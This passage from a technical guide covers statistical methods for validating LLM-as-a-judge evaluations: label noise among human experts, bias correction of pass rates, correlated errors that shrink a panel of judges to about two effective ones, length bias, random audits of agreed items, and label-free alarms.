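A judge can be unsure about an item for two reasons. The experts themselves may split on it, in which case more labels will only confirm the split. Or the judge may not know what the experts think, and then a few labels will help a lot. Lail separates the two. Let $p$ be the unknown shares of experts who would choose each label and $m$ the current best estimate of those shares. The entropy $H$, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread, then divides as

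$$H(m) = \underbrace{E[H(p)]}_{\text{expert disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y; p)}_{\text{what one more label } y \text{ would teach}}$$

Escalating on total uncertainty, the left side, mixes real disagreement among experts with uncertainty that more labels can reduce. Lail's estimate of the shares treats the judge's prediction as a number of human labels. Suppose the prediction is worth five labels and the judge expects 80% of experts to pass an item. If five experts then label it and only one passes it, the new estimate is (4 + 1) / 10, or 50%. The remaining uncertainty is now mostly about real disagreement, so the next label should go to a different item.

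Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, by sending a tenth of the items for more labels. Picking the items with the most reducible uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 for picking by total uncertainty. Picking the items with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for reducible uncertainty. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the sentence pairs, so the items' reducible uncertainty differed mostly because of how many labels they had. Until somebody tests the method on more varied items, an evaluator can start by picking those with the fewest labels.

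### When people disagree too

Noise in human labels limits how well any threshold can be calibrated. He et al., who showed how often software-engineering raters disagree, also measured how this disagreement affects three LLM judges, all since superseded. Six people rated how well each of 400 descriptions captured a code change. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the median human rating. The human column compares each rater with the median of the other five.

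| Human ratings | Items | One person | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 34 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Within one point | 186 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Two or more points apart | 180 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The judges are clearly worse than a person on the first two groups. On the contested items, Opus and Gemini do about as well as a person, because a person does badly on them too. When a judge disagrees with the label on a contested item, that is therefore only weak evidence that the judge is faulty, and the items on which people agree are a better test.

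Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look inconsistent, so any new rater looks good in comparison. On code summaries that the raters disagreed on, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person also beat the baseline, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. One group of raters should decide which items are contested, and a different group should supply the labels.

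In the extreme case, human labels are too noisy to calibrate anything. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated legal reasoning for comprehensiveness with an alpha of only 0.09. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with one another much better, at 0.41, but their correlations with the average human score were between 0.16 and 0.33. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of only about 0.23, so even a judge that gave the true scores would have a correlation of about 0.48 with that average. The judges' low correlations may therefore partly reflect noisy labels, although the paper warns against using the judges in place of people. The evaluator needs a clearer rubric before testing any judge.

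#### Could the judge replace one of the people?

When experts disagree, a fairer test is whether the judge agrees with them as closely as one of them agrees with the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. It then subtracts a margin $\varepsilon$ from the omitted annotator's success rate, because human labels cost more. If a paired t-test shows that the judge's success rate exceeds this reduced rate, the judge wins against that annotator. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

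Law exams are a natural use for this test. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 German law exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18 with a pass mark of 4. In the *BenGER* study itself, three people graded each of 45 solutions blind, and two LLM judges from different providers passed the test on the human-written solutions.

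The original test needs the same annotators on every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It draws random panels of human labels, replaces one label in each panel with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the setups, and the task had the largest effect on whether they passed.

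Human agreement also gives a ceiling for any cut-off. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded 1,994 answers, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. A team that required a kappa of 0.85 from a judge on those answers would be asking for more agreement than the experts reached themselves. Of the 54 judges in the study, 27 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or slightly better.

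#### An ambiguous item or a bad judge

Flagged items tend to be ones that people find hard. On the items that Jung and colleagues' judges declined, an average of 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority label, compared with 90.2% on the items the judges accepted. To find out what a flag means, an evaluator can collect several independent human labels for a sample of flagged items and rerun the judges on the same items.

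| People | Judges on reruns | Meaning of the flag | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | One judge keeps contradicting them | The judge is wrong | Correct the item, and change the prompt or judge if the error recurs |
| Agree | A judge changes its verdict | The item is near that judge's borderline | Average more runs or use a stronger judge |
| Split | Any result | The item is ambiguous | Clarify the rubric, or report the split |

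Three labels are too few to call an item clear. If each person has an even chance of passing an item, three people will be unanimous 25% of the time and five people about 6% of the time. The Thai bar essay C1 split its three examiners, so it belongs in the last row. Whether a judge's verdict on it counted as an error would depend on which examiner the evaluator had asked.

### Correct the average for the judge's errors

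A team that publishes a pass rate can use labels to remove the judge's bias from it, without fixing any single verdict. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge's own pass rate $p$ is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct imperfect medical tests:

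$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes half of a system's answers, the system's estimated accuracy is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 33%, so the raw score is 17 points too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this judge overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any system above 75%, so raw scores also understate the differences between systems.

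The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are estimates. With $n$ judged answers, $m_0$ labelled wrong answers and $m_1$ labelled correct ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 100 labels of each kind and a very large $n$, the 95% interval extends about 10.5 points on either side of the 33%. If the team had ignored the judge and asked people to label 200 random answers, the interval would extend only 6.5 points on either side.

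Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can do better than human labels alone. At 90%, the corrected estimate does better for systems whose true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, but the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the corrected win rates were nearly unbiased, but their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

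Another estimator adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled items to the judge's pass rate. With 200 random labels in the example, its interval is about 6.3 points either way, slightly narrower than with human labels alone. It assumes the labelled items have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the batch. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it tolerates a different mix, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A team that labelled disputed items at a higher rate has to apply the sampling weights with either estimator.

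A judge's sensitivity and specificity often change with the system being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one calibration set for several systems can distort the estimates, especially comparisons between systems. Suppose an old and a new system are both right on 50% of answers, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from each. The new system's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. The raw pass rates are 60% for the old system and 65% for the new one. Correcting both with the old system's figures gives 50% and 58%, which increases the false gain from 5 points to 8.

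Averaging only the verdicts that a selective rule accepts doesn't solve the problem either, because judges tend to accept the easier items. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, kept this problem small by having native speakers label 59% of the 170,520 answers to their riddles. Rules and two LLM judges scored most of the rest, and the accuracy figures leave out unresolved cases. A team that can't afford so many labels should have people grade a random sample of the items its judges decline, then weight those labels in the average to represent all the declined items.

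## Check the items on which the judges agree

Every limit so far depends on disagreement, so none can flag an item on which the judges make the same mistake. Such mistakes can be common. In the study of financial answers, they made up more than half of each judge's errors.

### Why a shared error cancels

Split each judge's error into a part $C$ that all the judges share and a part $E$ of its own. Subtracting one score from the other gives

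$$(T + C + E_A) - (T + C + E_B) = E_A - E_B$$

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels any error they share along with the true score, so no threshold on the gap can detect that error, however tight it is. With pass/fail verdicts, two judges that are both wrong about an item always agree.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four open-weight models read the same extracts from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and record whether each report stated a numerical limit from a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed one rule for all four models so that loan documents attached to a report also counted. Each model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but no pair's disagreement rate moved by more than 0.3 points. The change also reduced the measured rise in such disclosures between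 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 percentage points to under 8.

Other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 420 of the reports in full. Of 220 reports in which all four original models had found no limit, 16 did state one. Weighted to the full set, the error rate was about 5%, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a limit. All 16 errors came from something the four models shared, such as the choice of extracts, the prompt or the script that parsed the numbers. A fifth model in the same pipeline would probably have made most of the same errors.

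### The effective number of judges

To measure how far judges share errors, the evaluator needs reference labels. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the judges' error rates and $p_{AB}$ the share of items that both get wrong. The correlation of their errors is

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{p_{AB} - \varepsilon_A\varepsilon_B}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_A(1-\varepsilon_A)\,\varepsilon_B(1-\varepsilon_B)}}$$

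The correlation between the judges' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same items. On the financial answers, DeepSeek was wrong 8.6% of the time and Claude 10.0%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.9% of answers. Both were actually wrong on about 5.1%, which gives a correlation of 0.50.

Correlated errors make a panel's average noisier, in the same way that clustered items inflated the count of disagreements in a batch. With $k$ judges and a mean correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average error is $1 + (k-1)\bar\rho$ times as large as it would be with independent judges. The panel is therefore worth

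$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For the two financial judges that is 1.33. As a panel grows, the figure approaches $1/\bar\rho$ and never exceeds it. It describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people have labelled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct. On the first dataset, MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

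$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

In a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, the majority was right on about 94% of the MNLI items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the effective number of judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

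All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those, which leaves about 29 unanimous errors. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong label. All nine were wrong on 51 items in total, but on about 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, so a disagreement check would have flagged them.

Disagreement was still a useful signal. The majority was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items with any dissent, so reviewing those items would have covered about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would also have meant reading two thirds of the batch.

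The study has several limits. Its tasks all have a short list of allowed answers, so the figures may not hold for essays or code reviews. All nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. Identifying the best judge required the labels, which a team that needs a panel may not have.

The reference labels are also debatable, because the most common human answer on a contested item may be only one of several reasonable readings. Kohli estimates that ten people picked at random would be equivalent to only 5.8 independent judges on MNLI, since people also tend to miss the same contested items. The nine LLM judges' figure of 2.18 looks less extreme compared with 5.8 than with nine. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low figure, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose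 the same label.

### Do newer judges share fewer errors?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
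| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors. Part of this may come from mistakes in the benchmark, because every judge that gives the right verdict on a mislabelled item is marked wrong. If three judges were each wrong on 5% of items, independently, and 3% of the labels were wrong, their measured error correlation would be 0.33 even though their true errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker open-weight panel, where label mistakes are a much smaller share of the apparent errors.

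Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the ChaosNLI datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective judges, no more than Kohli found with nine. The panel's value depends on what it is used for. When Li and colleagues compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of human labels, instead of marking each vote right or wrong, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

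The main contrary evidence comes from problems with many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered 530 mathematics problems and never agreed on a wrong answer. On 198 hard science questions, they agreed on six answers that were marked wrong, but the marking script had wrongly rejected two of them. The other four came from a shared convention or assumption. Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness on such problems because models that err independently will rarely reach the same wrong answer.

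Multiple-choice questions fall in between. According to *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance. Most LLM judges return a verdict or a score from a short scale, so their task is closer to multiple choice than to the mathematics problems.

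### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares the cheap judge JEV with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa on seven sets of human ratings. Its last column compares one human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | One person with the others |
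|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Chat turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chats | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on every set. That alone doesn't prove a shared bias, since noisy labels would have the same effect, and on four of the sets a judge matched the labels better than one person matched the others. Noisy labels are less likely to explain the essay results, where 36.3% of people's scores were a 4 or 5 but no judge gave more than 4.2%. An alarm that compares the judges' averages would miss most of this severity because all the judges were severe.

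Rao and Callison-Burch also compared JEV's 84 most confident wrong verdicts with the other three judges' verdicts on the same items. The other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from each judge's own tendencies. The human raters had split on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Unstated conventions among the raters or similarities in the judges' training data could also explain the pattern, and the study can't separate these causes.

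### A length bonus that every reliability check missed

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* deliberately builds a fault into its simulated data by making all three models, but not the human raters, give higher scores to longer requests. The models' scores still passed every usual check. Their reliability was high, as reported earlier, and their average over four wordings and three models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores and almost the same mean.

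These checks missed the length bonus because every judge gave it. The bonus cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from another's, and a G-study counts it as a real difference between items, so it raised the reliability coefficient. The item variance component was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the human raters, and the length bonus accounted for some of the difference.

To measure the effect of length, the author subtracted the average human score from the models' score for each request and regressed the difference on length. The models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, which was 9.5 words. A request 19 words longer than another would gain almost half a point on a scale of 0 to 5. That could easily reverse a comparison between two systems if one writes longer text.

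### Audit a random sample of agreed items

The most direct remedy is to have people label some of the items on which the judges agree. If they find no errors among $n$ randomly chosen items, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an audit of 60 agreed items finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. For 300 items, it is 1.0%. At the earlier prices of 2 per review and 20 per error, reviewing agreed items is worthwhile only if more than 10% of them are wrong, so an audit of 60 items, which costs 120, justifies leaving the rest unreviewed if it finds no errors. An audit of that size can still miss rarer errors. If 2% of agreed items are wrong, it has a 30% chance of finding none of the errors.

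It makes sense to sample unanimous passes and unanimous fails separately, because their error rates can differ. In Gun's study, the models were wrong about 2 of the 140 reports that all four flagged as having a limit, and about 16 of the 220 that none flagged. Auditors should work from the full source, because anyone who reads only the judges' extracts will miss the same evidence the judges missed. Finding the cause of an error matters more than correcting the one item, since a line missing from the prompt will have affected other items too.

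When the judges seem to be wrong, the label may be wrong instead. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models agreed with one another but not with the official answer on 134 of 1,500 questions, and these are good candidates for relabelling. An auditor will miss any mistake they share with the judges, such as when both misread an ambiguous rubric in the same way.

### Choose judges that fail on different items

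Using judges from different developers is sensible but helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation averaged 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different developers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

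Mixing strong and weak judges lowered the correlation more, to only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. But the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate on RewardBench than the three best judges alone, because the weaker judges were often wrong. The mixed panel did better than those three on a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage. It was right on 71.3% of pairs, compared with 68.0% for the three judges.

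As a compromise, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models that made different errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and another measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. They chose the replacements using human labels, so a team that uses this method has to label a sample first. Changing the models can't remove errors that come from the prompt, rubric or extracts that every judge receives.

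### Probe for length, position and shared rules

The length regression works for any measurable feature, such as the number of bullet points or the share of technical terms. It needs human scores, and it can't detect a preference that the people share with the judges. Swapping the order of two responses needs no labels and reveals a position bias that rerunning the judges in the same order does not. Ba and colleagues report that their combined score, which takes such changes into account, finds more of the wrong verdicts on which a panel mostly agrees than scores based on the judges' uncertainty alone.

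The evaluator can test the pipeline in a similar way to Gun's experiment, by changing one rule that all the judges share, such as how much of a document they see, and comparing the average score before and after. If the average changes, the result depends on that rule, even if the judges agree as well as before. The test doesn't show which version of the rule is right, and it can't find a bias that nobody thought to test for.

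### Combine the votes without assuming independence

Majority voting treats each judge's vote as independent evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and allows this to differ between items whose true label is 1 and those whose true label is 0.

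Suppose judges 2 and 3 usually agree when the true label is 0 and usually disagree when it is 1. If both vote 1, the majority is 1 however judge 1 votes. As an invented example, suppose both vote 1 on 35% of items whose true label is 0 and on 25% of items whose true label is 1, and judge 1 is right 60% of the time. If judge 1 votes 0, the probability of these three votes is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 under label 0 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 under label 1. If the two labels are equally common, 0 is about twice as likely, so the majority is probably wrong.

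The method learns these patterns from the votes, without labels. With ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 91.2% in judging whether a text answers a question, and from 69.5% to 79.2% on toxic comments. On summaries, it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 80.1%, but a weighted vote that still assumed independence reached 73.7%, so most of that gain came from correcting each judge's leaning. *CARE* (2026) has a similar aim and models hidden factors that influence several judges at once.

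Other results are less encouraging. Kohli tried two standard weighting methods that ignore dependence between judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues ranked items by how independent the judges behind each majority were, but this never beat ranking by the majority alone on eight factuality datasets. A team should therefore check any such method on about 100 labelled items before replacing the majority vote.

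If the shared error has a known direction, a simpler rule may be enough. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote misjudged a system's share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 percentage points. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models rejected cut the largest error to 2.8 points, and a correction fitted to human labels for five systems cut it to 1.2.

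No method that uses only the judges' votes can pick out the few wrong items among those that every judge passed, because those items all have the same votes.

### Alarms that need no labels

Two judges that disagree often enough cannot both be accurate, and comparing how many responses each judge fails can show the same thing. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 responses, and the team requires each to grade at least 90% of the good responses and 90% of the bad ones correctly. Judge A fails 5 responses and judge B fails 30. If A meets the requirement, at most 5 responses are bad. B must then have failed at least 25 good responses, which is more than the 10% it is allowed. At least one judge therefore does not meet the requirement, whatever the correct grades are.

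*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* turns this into a procedure that tries every possible count of each label in the answer key and raises the alarm only if none fits. It can't raise a false alarm if every item has one correct answer and the program is correct. The paper's own example shows why the program must be correct. It uses 25 pairs from MT-Bench and concludes that GPT-4 and a panel of people could not both be right on more than half of the items with each correct label. But an answer key with 7 wins for response A, 13 for response B and 5 ties is consistent with the recorded verdicts. GPT-4 would be right on 4, 10 and 5 of these and the panel on 4, 13 and 3, so the procedure should not have raised the alarm.

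The alarm may also go off because the items have no single correct answer. Two judges that give identical verdicts can never trigger it, because both would be perfect under an answer key that matched their verdicts.
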